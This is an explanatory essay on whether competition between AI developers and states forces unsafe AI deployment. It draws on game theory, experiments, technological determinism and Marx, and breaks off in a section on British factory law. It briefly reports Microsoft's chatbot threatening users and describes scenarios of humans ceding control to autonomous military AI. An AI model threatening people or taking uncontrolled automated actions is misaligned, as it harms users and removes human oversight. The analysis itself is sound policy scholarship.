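# Does competition force unsafe AI? Race pressure as a determinism about incentives

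## What is the claim that competition will force unsafe AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investment, and the United States and China compete for the military and economic power that AI may bring. Many writers on AI risk count this competition among the main dangers. Their claim, the race premise, is that competitive pressure will lead somebody to deploy unsafe or autonomous AI, whatever the individuals involved prefer. Deploying a system means putting it to use, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The premise does not depend on anyone in the industry having bad character.

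Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All of them work on autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little or no human approval of individual steps. For example, an agent told to fix a bug may read the code, write a fix, test it and install it before anyone has looked at it.

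Race pressure is the loss an actor expects if it is slower or more careful than its rivals. Because it depends on what the actor expects, a company can be under heavy race pressure from a competitor that is in fact far behind. A race to the bottom occurs when rivals lower their standards step by step because each fears losing to the others. Rivals can also race to the top, raising their standards because customers, staff or regulators reward the more careful firm.

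The standard game-theory model of the bad case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to spend six more months testing a model. A laboratory that skips the tests reaches the market first if its rival tests, and avoids arriving late in a market its rival already holds if its rival skips them too. Each laboratory does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them, though both would have preferred that both test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, applied this model to laboratories and countries in the summer of 2026.

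The prisoner's dilemma may not be quite the right model. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin also wrote that the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but his explanation was that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. That fits an assurance game at least as well, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. Reliable information about the rival may be enough to secure restraint in an assurance game, but in a true prisoner's dilemma a laboratory would skip the tests even if it knew for certain that its rival was testing, unless something such as a large fine changed what it stood to gain or lose.

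### The argument step by step

People rarely state the race premise in full. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Several rivals are able to build powerful AI.
2. Moving faster, or letting AI act with less human approval, gives a rival an advantage.
3. Safety costs speed.
4. The rivals cannot make binding agreements to hold back.
5. Competitors overtake whoever holds back, or somebody less cautious takes their place.
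6. So somebody deploys unsafe AI, whatever the individuals involved want.

The chapter "AI Race" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), is an early statement of the whole argument. It was written at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its main example of a corporate AI race is Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, when chief executive Satya Nadella said "A race starts today". Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. The chapter's picture of the technology is now out of date, but its reasoning has aged less. It argues that developers who follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower, which gives unscrupulous developers an advantage, and that competition is likely to sweep along even companies that want to take more care. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside thought that if there were an existential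 catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, the most likely reason would be a failure to halt these races by agreement.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei made much the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He runs Anthropic, a frontier developer that several former OpenAI employees founded with a stronger emphasis on safety. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop without a means of enforcement. He also wrote that taking time to build AI carefully is in real tension with the need for democracies to stay ahead, which is a geopolitical form of step 3.

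### What evidence bears on each step

Whether several rivals can build powerful AI is the easiest step to check, because observers can estimate how far one developer or country is behind another. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The size of the lead matters more than its existence. A developer three years ahead could spend a year on safety and still be first, which a three-week lead would not allow. Policy can also change the lead. Amodei wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and then to use some of the time gained to build AI more carefully.

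The relevant evidence on whether speed and autonomy give an advantage (step 2) is sales, valuations and contests between people and machines. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, money that the frontier developers must earn back by outpacing competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to simulated dogfights in 2020 in which an AI agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's own model was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, so at least one developer that worries openly about autonomy finds it worth having. None of this quite shows that being *first* is an advantage. Mills also noted that frontier developers must stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models can be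 cheaper, and some customers think they are safer, so a developer can lose business to a rival that is behind it.

The claim that safety slows development (step 3) is the one people in the industry dispute most openly. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to move as fast as it can but says that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, as Free Press Journal reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Others say the threat of civil or criminal liability will push companies to make their products safe. They are right about some safety work, since a model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. But the race premise needs only one safety measure that turns out to be necessary and either takes months or means withholding a model that customers would pay for. The useful evidence is therefore how long testing delays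 a release, how much computing power a developer gives to safety research that it could have used for training, and whether buyers notice the difference.

The evidence on binding agreements (step 4) includes what competition law allows, whether inspectors can verify a promise to slow down, and what happened to earlier treaties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which he came round to calling for slower progress, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers had made a similar point in July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reported that Sacks questioned why the companies should need Washington's approval to slow down at all. The question is fair, since any single company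 can slow down whenever it likes, but it does not answer the worry about what the others would do next.

Step 5 calls for histories of companies and governments that held back, to show whether they lost and whether holding back was the reason. Hendrycks and colleagues offered OpenAI as a case. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and took on a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that natural selection will favour the most competitive AI systems, but that is a separate argument. Expected losses do not always happen, however. Amodei recalled that many people had warned Anthropic against opposing government policy on AI, and that the company's valuation then rose more than sixfold in a year. That example is only weak evidence about races, because it concerns politics rather than slow releases.

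Hendrycks and colleagues stated the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In their abstract, they wrote that competitive environments "compel" actors to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it; in the chapter, they wrote that the race makes dangerous outcomes more likely. One clear case of a rival that faced strong pressure, held back and survived would count heavily against the stronger claim but barely affect the weaker one. An accident by itself supports neither claim. Their next chapter is about disasters that happened under little competitive pressure, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Anyone who cites an AI accident as evidence for the race premise has to show that the developer would have been more careful without the rival.

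### Companies and states

The commercial version of the premise concerns companies and the geopolitical version concerns states. They differ most at step 4, though people often treat them as the same. Companies in one country live under a government that can impose the same rule on all of them, which removes the advantage of breaking it. No government has that authority over both the United States and China. Amodei made the same distinction in January 2026. He thought a common legal framework could deal with the race between companies inside democracies, but he hoped only to slow authoritarian states down by withholding chips.

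Some commercial pressure comes from investors rather than rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. When the heads of the leading laboratories jointly called for a slowdown that month, AI stocks fell, as Martin noted. An agreement covering every company would remove the fear of being overtaken but would still disappoint investors who had paid for rapid growth, so a prisoner's dilemma between laboratories cannot fully explain the pressure.

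In the geopolitical version, the feared loss is larger and harder to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Rational leaders might then accept a risk of human extinction they would otherwise find unthinkable. The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If refraining raised the chance of defeat only slightly, the same leaders would have little reason to gamble. So the pressure on states depends a good deal on whether falling behind in AI would mean defeat, and on what each government believes about that.

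### Releasing unsafe AI and handing over decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of deploying unsafe AI or ceding control to AI, which are different problems. An unsafe release is a single event in which a developer puts out a system before it has good reason to think the system is safe. Ceding control is usually gradual, and each step can look sensible. A company lets AI draft its emails, then run a process, then a department, because competitors are doing so at lower cost. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a company that refuses to do this with a clothing maker that keeps manual looms after its rivals have bought industrial ones.

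In their harsher military example, commanders who have long insisted on human approval come to fear a surprise attack too fast for people to answer, so they let AI systems retaliate automatically. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to do so. Then one system reports an attack that has not happened. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received such a report, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. If an automated system had replaced him, nobody would have made that judgement.

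Step 3 is open to dispute for unsafe releases, since some safety work makes a product better. For handing over decisions, it is nearly true by definition, because a person who checks each step takes time, and the checking takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. The doubtful step in that case is the claim that autonomy gives an advantage. An agent that makes expensive mistakes when nobody is watching gives its owner no advantage, and a company may keep people in charge for purely commercial reasons. Those reasons weaken as agents become more reliable. Better testing would therefore help against unsafe releases but could speed up the handing over of decisions, because it would give companies grounds to trust the agents.

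### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

People who warn of catastrophe use the race premise to argue for coordination. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the July 2026 employee statement with the comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that everyone must slow down together. Hendrycks and colleagues ended their chapter by proposing safety regulation, international agreements, human oversight of important decisions and public control of general-purpose AI. These proposals would be pointless if nothing could be done about step 4. People who argue this way think governments can change the present lack of binding agreements.

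Those who think slowing down is futile or harmful take that absence as more or less permanent, at least between states, and conclude that their own side should go faster. Sacks warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. In September President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk made it, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Many in this camp do not accept the whole argument. They agree that rivals are close, that speed brings an advantage and that the cautious will lose, but like Huang they deny that going fast has to be unsafe. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people can work out how to scale AI models safely through willpower,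 which would mean that a real race could still have an acceptable outcome.

Some people who fear catastrophe also question whether the premise holds "whatever the individuals involved want". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thinks the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. He told Mills that the researchers and employees who scale AI "are doing something wrong". That judgement makes little sense unless they could do otherwise.

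## Is the claim about technology or about incentives?

Someone who thinks that AI developers have no choice may mean that the technology forces their decisions or that competition does. Changing the law may be most of the solution if the cause is competition, but it will achieve little if the cause is the technology.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, without anyone really steering it, and determines how people live. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes this as the strong form. In a weaker form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum matters more. Economic determinism is the view that economic relations, including competition, determine how people and institutions act. Scholars such as Robert Heilbroner and Bruce Bimber have disagreed over how far Karl Marx held either view.

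### Three tests

Three thought experiments help tell these views apart. The first changes only the rules, meaning the laws, agreements and penalties that decide who gains or loses by an action. The second changes only the technology, and the third replaces the people in charge. The table shows what each view predicts in its pure form.

| What changes | Technological determinism | Economic determinism | Race premise |
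| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rules | Same outcome | Different outcome | Different outcome |
| The technology | Different outcome | Same outcome | Different outcome, if safety became free or speed stopped paying |
| The people in charge | Same outcome | Same outcome | Same outcome |

The race premise differs from technological determinism because it depends on the rules rivals face. It assumes that they cannot make binding agreements to hold back, so the argument fails if they can. A fatal crash in early 2018 shows how much can depend on incentives even when the technology stays the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount that commentators first blamed the vision system of Uber's self-driving car, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled the emergency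 brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The same car would probably have stopped under a rule against disabling the brake. But the engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit, and that kind of pressure can exist in a company with no competitors.

The premise is not pure economic determinism either. Suppose that a full safety test of a new model took one afternoon. The same companies would compete for the same customers under the same laws, but hardly any would skip the test. The premise therefore depends on facts about AI, above all that safety takes time and that companies benefit from moving faster.

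If competition forces unsafe AI whatever the people in charge prefer, replacing them should make no difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective. They assume that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

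Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offer some evidence on this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online participants, each playing a company in a technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had often played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

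Before the race, the participants completed a standard task measuring their appetite for risk, but their results did not significantly predict who would play unsafe. The rival's last move was a significant predictor. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. So replacing a bold player with a cautious one made no detectable difference, roughly as the premise predicts.

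This is modest support, because Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of the rival's moves by exploring the data afterwards, and the two other hypotheses they had registered in advance did not hold up. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played without one. Another finding points the other way, since players who chose unsafe in the first round, before they had seen the rival do anything, were more likely to choose it later. Something about the person mattered, even if it was not their measured taste for risk.

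The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are supposed to include everything the players care about. A chief executive who cares enough about avoiding a catastrophe is therefore no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model of the game cannot by itself show that preferences are irrelevant. They would be irrelevant if competitors overtook or replaced anyone who was cautious, but that claim needs separate evidence.

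### Competition as the cause of technological change

The best-known attempt to explain why technology might look autonomous is *On Technological Determinism* (2015), by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance. It attributes this appearance mainly to competition. Dafoe noted that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" dismissively. He thought it more productive to apply the term to any claim that puts greater emphasis on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society.

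Dafoe begins with the meaning of "technology", which can cover machines alone or also the skills and organisations that people need to run them. A very broad definition makes determinism almost trivially true, because if an army's chain of command counts as technology, then technology clearly shapes society. Dafoe then separates the different claims that are called determinism. Someone can believe that technology shapes society without believing that nobody steers it.

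Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents, known as constructivists, may both be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Constructivists study how engineers, customers and officials shape a technology as they argue over it. Up close, a technology's history is full of choices that could have gone another way. Over centuries and continents, many of those choices cancel out or stop mattering, and determinism fits better.

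The last step is a mechanism Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies try out different combinations of machines and institutions. Some make a society richer or stronger in war, and its rivals must then adopt something similar or risk losing trade, territory or independence. Economic and military competition therefore confines societies to certain paths, even if many people dislike where those paths lead. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which holds that something always selects among the variants, though not necessarily competition. The constructivists' account applies when a profession's tastes or a regulator's demands select the variants.

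Despite its name, Dafoe's mechanism is about incentives. It fails the test for pure technological determinism because rival societies could again take other paths if an authority above them removed the penalty for falling behind. Steps 2 and 5 of the race premise, that speed or autonomy gives an advantage and that competitors overtake whoever holds back, describe the same mechanism with companies in place of societies.

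Scale is a harder problem for the race premise, which people usually invoke to explain what one company must do this year. Determinism fits worst at that scale. Dafoe's mechanism can support the prediction that some country will automate most of its economy this century, but not the claim that a particular laboratory must forgo six more months of testing, because the competitive effects of a mistake may take decades to appear and the laboratory may be wrong about its rivals. People usually set small-scale choices aside because they expect them to average out, but that reason is weaker for AI. If a single bad release could do irreversible harm, one board's decision might determine the long-run outcome.

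### A technological determinist and two replies

The best source for real technological determinism is the AI industry. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the view in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. They compare trying to prevent this to putting barriers in a stream that will reach the valley floor anyway. They conclude that AI agents that fully replace human workers will arrive, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them.

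Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Their second is that isolated societies develop in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found a civilisation with irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army, though it had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

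Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that particular people are replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. They are much weaker evidence that rules make no difference, because Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies that rewarded inventors with patents. They also concern whether somebody invents a thing, which is a different question from whether a company releases it before finishing the tests.

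Barnett and colleagues also compare nuclear energy with nuclear weapons, which is close to a historical version of the technology test. Governments could restrict nuclear energy because coal, oil and gas did much the same job at a similar price. Many countries built and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them, because nothing else was nearly as powerful. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. This explanation relies on incentives, and they say themselves that "unavoidable economic incentives" and physical constraints together fix the future. Their view counts as technological determinism only because they think changing the rules could at most delay the result.

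Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that such a rule can never be proved wrong, since its defenders can always say that a technology nobody developed must not have offered a decisive advantage. That objection is fair if they judge the advantage afterwards, but less so if they estimate it beforehand, as Barnett and colleagues partly do for human cloning, which they count as a possible exception while expecting its benefits to take decades. Drago's better example is the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on toys but never on carts, although they built wide, paved roads. Dafoe's mechanism can account for this more easily than a fixed order of invention can, because they had no neighbours with carts to outcompete them.

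*Water Above the Ocean*, another reply, is by a self-described technodeterminist who still rejects the conclusion. It accepts that technology shapes society. Rice needs shared irrigation, and so larger groups, while wheat suits family farms. Ploughing rewards physical strength, whereas hoe farming lets women do more of the valuable work and tends to produce less patriarchal societies. But it denies that people must follow their incentives, or that an eventual destination makes the route unimportant. The Amish still exist, just as some water has stayed frozen in glaciers for over a million years instead of reaching the ocean. Britain was bound to lose its empire, on this account, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

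The two essays agree on more than their tone suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can delay a technology, and delay is most of what people who call for slower AI progress ask for. If safety research needs five more years, it matters a great deal whether full automation arrives in 2030 or 2035, even if its arrival is inevitable. An inevitable technology can still take a safe or an unsafe form, so the race premise does not follow from Mechanize's position even if that position is right.

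### What critics call determinism

Critics of AI forecasts use the word more loosely. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one manifesto-style text from each of three camps. They asked, among other things, whether each text depicts AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. The texts were *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does to marginalised people now.

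Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR's researchers. In MIRI's text, powerful incentives drive an arms race towards catastrophe. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets as the only way to prosper. DAIR's researchers also challenge deterministic stories, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read them as expecting AI to entrench inequality as long as institutions stay as they are.

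The comparison is useful because it shows that the driving force in these accounts is an arms race, a market or a social hierarchy, rather than machines developing by their own logic. "Deterministic" seems too strong, however, because each camp thinks the future would change if people adopted its programme. MIRI, for example, wants an international "off switch". These forecasts are conditional predictions, which can be sensible. Three texts are a small sample, and another reader might classify them differently.

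Jedlička makes a similar charge against gradual-disempowerment scenarios, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their work and decisions. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements or a change in public opinion. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an open door, in which an invention opens the door and people decide whether to walk through. The objection about missing feedback is a good one, but the label fits less well, because he quotes the phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" from one of the scenarios he criticises. Roland's image also leaves out the most important difficulty here, which is that people may decide to walk through because they expect a rival to do so first.

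### Do technical facts set the incentives?

A critic could say that the distinction between technology and incentives is artificial, because the incentives depend on technical facts. A trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy compared with training it, so a ban has to hold nearly everywhere. Inspectors may find it hard to tell training apart from other work in a data centre. If the first country to build superhuman AI could keep its lead for good, coming second would be a disaster. On this view, the claim that competition forces unsafe AI is ultimately a claim about the technology.

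Zwetsloot and Dafoe give some support to the premise of this objection. They cite a well-known but disputed view that railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure on governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves.

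*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how much technical facts can change a race between two states with no authority above them. In its model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. The rational choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build the technology.

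A simplified version, in which laws and treaties stay fixed, shows the effect. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C. The states are equally matched, a state that races alone is sure to win, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether one state races or both do. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3. If the rival is already racing, racing too is always better, because the risk is the same either way. So the states face a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.3 and an assurance game when it is above 2.3. If the loser shares in the benefits, so that a safe loss is worth 0.3, the threshold drops to about 1.3.

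The objection is therefore right that technical facts help to set the payoffs, but it does not follow that they fix the outcome. Roussel and colleagues model the winner's advantage as depending partly on how hostile the two states are, which is a political matter. They also point out that states act on the cost they *perceive*. A president who puts that cost, C, at 1 will race, and one who puts it at 3 will pause if the other side seems trustworthy, so replacing the people in charge can change the result. Earlier choices also shaped the technical facts. Drago notes that Google did not maximise its profits when it published the research behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit. On this account, the present race started sooner because of choices that the market did not dictate.

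Rules and technology can each change developers' payoffs independently. A law could make developers pay for accidents, or engineers could find a cheap way to check what a data centre is doing. Determinism about technology and determinism about incentives would be the same claim only if the technical facts made every agreement unenforceable. Whether they do is an empirical question. If they do, the most likely reason is that compliance is too hard to verify.

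### How strong is the premise meant to be?

The race premise is a determinism about incentives, with technical facts among its assumptions. People hold it at roughly three strengths.

The **inevitability** claim is that somebody will deploy unsafe AI under any rules governments could realistically adopt, whoever is in charge. Barnett and colleagues come closest to this claim, though they make it about full automation, which they welcome. If the claim were true, people could only prepare or join in. One enforceable agreement that lasted as long as safety work needed would refute it.

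In the **strong tendency** version of the claim, race pressure makes unsafe deployment likely under present rules. Replacing a few executives would not change that, but different rules could. The calls for regulation and treaties by Hendrycks and colleagues depend on this version and are incompatible with the claim that unsafe deployment is inevitable. Strong evidence against this version would require several cases in which developers under real pressure held back and did not lose out.

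A modest version of the claim is that race pressure is one of several influences on safety. It raises the risk, as do impatient investors, careless managers and mistakes, while customers, courts and staff push the other way. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, supports this version by arguing that competition has harmed safety in some industries and not in others. On this version, it matters a good deal who runs a laboratory. To support a stronger one, defenders would need to show that developers facing closer rivals took more risks than similar developers who did not.

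## What do Marx and later theories of economic determinism show?

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that competition overrides what owners want. He was writing about the working day in English industry, where boys in some trades worked through the night. He wrote that this did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", because free competition imposes the requirements of capitalist production on each owner as "external coercive laws".

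### Competition and the working day

Marx assumed that an employer buys a worker's whole day for roughly what it costs to keep the worker alive and working. Extra hours then add output without adding much to wages, and they keep expensive machinery in use.

An invented example shows how this puts pressure on a kind owner. Two mills each spend 60 shillings a day on wages and 60 on buildings and machines, and each makes 10 yards of cloth an hour. Without counting the cotton, the cloth costs 1 shilling a yard at a mill that runs for 12 hours and 1.2 shillings at one that runs for 10. If the first owner cuts the price to 1.1 shillings, the second loses money on every yard. The second owner must lengthen the day, save money some other way or eventually close.

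Marx saw that owners as a group had a reason to limit working hours, because overworked people die young and replacing them costs money. But that cost fell on all employers, while the extra output went to the owner who demanded the longer day. Each owner hoped that the eventual crash would hit somebody else. Employers could also easily find replacements in the countryside, Ireland and Germany. Marx compared this with slavery in the Americas, where planters had a financial reason to keep slaves alive only if new ones were expensive.

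Employers' own testimony supports the claim about pressure. Marx recounts that J. Simpson, who made paper boxes in London, told a government commission that after closing for the night he always felt restless in case others were working later and taking his orders. His worry is almost exactly what race pressure means. Cooksley, a Bristol maker of nails and chains, adopted the legal limits on hours before the law required it, then found that neighbouring works were tempting its boys to go on working for them after six in the evening.

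But these complaints are about lost orders and tired boys, not bankruptcies, and Cooksley was still in business when it complained. They show that restraint put firms at a disadvantage. Whether the disadvantage was enough to ruin a firm would have depended on how much longer its rivals worked and how thin its profits were.

### The hand-mill and the steam-mill

In his most famous remark about technology, Marx seems instead to treat the machine as the cause of the social order. In an 1847 attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist.

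In *Marx and the Machine*, MacKenzie (1984) calls the line memorable but misleading. It may not even be good history. MacKenzie cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, who found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could extract more dues from peasants who had to use a central water-mill. If so, the lords were choosing the technology that suited their power.

A preface that Marx wrote in 1859 gives the determinist reading a more serious basis. In it, he distinguishes the *forces of production*, which people use to produce things, from the *relations of production*, the economic relations between people, such as who owns the factory and who works for wages. The relations correspond to the forces' stage of development. Eventually the relations start to hold the forces back, and a period of social revolution begins.

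MacKenzie points out that this is technological determinism only if the forces of production are the same thing as technology and develop independently of the relations of production. Even Shaw, who defends the determinist reading in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, doubts the first condition, conceding that Marx also counted workers' skills and knowledge as productive forces, perhaps as the most important ones. The second condition fits badly with *Capital*, where Marx argued that social relations shaped the machinery of large-scale industry.

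### Which comes first, productive power or property?

Economic determinists disagree about which part of the economy determines the rest of society. Stillman, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, explains that some pick the forces of production, others the relations of production, and others both, with law, politics and ideas simply following from them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known defence of the first option in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that productive power tends to grow throughout history because people face scarcity and are clever and rational enough to adopt better ways of producing when they find them. The level of productive power then explains the economic structure, which gives that power the most scope to grow and, in a passage MacKenzie quotes, "obtains because it provides such scope". This is a functional explanation, which explains a thing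 by its useful effects. On this view, capitalism arose because it suited the further growth of productive power, and it produces that growth through competition.

The historian Robert Brenner argued almost the reverse in a series of essays beginning in 1976. He compared regions of Europe after the Black Death, which killed a large share of the population in the fourteenth century. Lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom. French peasants gained secure possession of small plots. English peasants became free, but lords kept control of most of the land and leased it to tenants, who had to compete for leases. Brenner argued that England was the only place where large numbers of farmers had to match the lowest costs or lose their land, and that this pressure made English farming more productive. Elsewhere peasants could feed themselves without selling much, and lords could raise their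 incomes by taking more from the peasants.

Historians have disputed Brenner's account of both England and France. But if it is broadly right, people's general wish to produce more cannot explain why productivity took off in one place and not another. A defender of Cohen could reply that England's system later spread because it was more productive. Like Dafoe's mechanism, though, that reply explains change over centuries better than it explains single decisions.

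In "Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism" (1990), the political scientist Bruce Bimber asked whether Marx was a technological determinist. He found that writers used the term for three claims. The first is that a society has come to value efficiency above everything else. The second is that technology has effects nobody intended. The third is that technology develops in a fixed order under laws of nature and makes society develop with it. Bimber argued that only the third claim is both about technology and determinist, and that Marx did not hold it, because human and economic motives drive change in his theory.

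Bimber's conclusion fits the argument about the working day. A steam engine can run for ten hours or for fifteen, and market competition from owners who ran theirs for longer pushed an owner towards fifteen. If Brenner is right, that pressure affects only people whose livelihood depends on competing in a market.

### When does technology seem to be in charge?

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, accepted more of the hand-mill line than Bimber did. He believed technology develops in a roughly fixed order, because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in ancient times, but a useful engine needed large iron cylinders, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit one. Heilbroner also thought that machines impose a way of working, since a steam-powered factory needs people in one place at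 fixed hours. But the Soviet Union had similar factories without capitalists, so he suggested that Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*.

The direction of technology depends partly on rewards. French and English inventors both developed interchangeable parts, but the system failed to take root in either country because their governments showed little interest or there was too little market incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

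Heilbroner therefore tied technological determinism to a historical period, one of "high capitalism and low socialism", when the means of controlling technology were still rudimentary. Technology seems most like an outside force when markets decide which machines people adopt and governments do little to soften the effects. He included socialism because a state that aims only to maximise output can drive technical change just as relentlessly, so competition between firms is not the only way to produce this effect.

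This makes determinism a matter of degree that public policy can alter. Heilbroner argued for the idea without testing it, and said he knew of no empirical studies of whether technology follows a fixed order. British factory law comes closer to a test, because Parliament regulated similar trades at different times.

### The potteries that asked for a law

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and employers ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 was the first to have a real effect. It covered textile mills, banned most work by children under nine and limited those under 13 to eight hours a day, a limit phased in over several years. Owners evaded the limit by moving children in and out of the mill over a fifteen-hour day, so inspectors could not tell how long each child had worked. According to Marx, some owners who obeyed the Act petitioned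 Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

The Ten Hours Act, which took full effect in 1848, ran into the same trouble. Mill owners sat as magistrates and acquitted one another. The inspector Leonard Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one case. Acts of 1850 and 1853 closed the loophole by generally limiting the work of women, young people and children to the hours between six in the morning and six in the evening. An inspector who found a child working outside those hours no longer had to reconstruct the child's whole day to show a violation.

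None of this covered the potteries of Staffordshire, where about 11,000 people under 18 worked in the early 1860s, some 4,500 of them aged 12 or younger. Their day lasted eleven or twelve hours under the best masters and up to fourteen under the worst. Many carried freshly moulded clay into drying stoves heated to between 120 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit (about 50 degrees Celsius).

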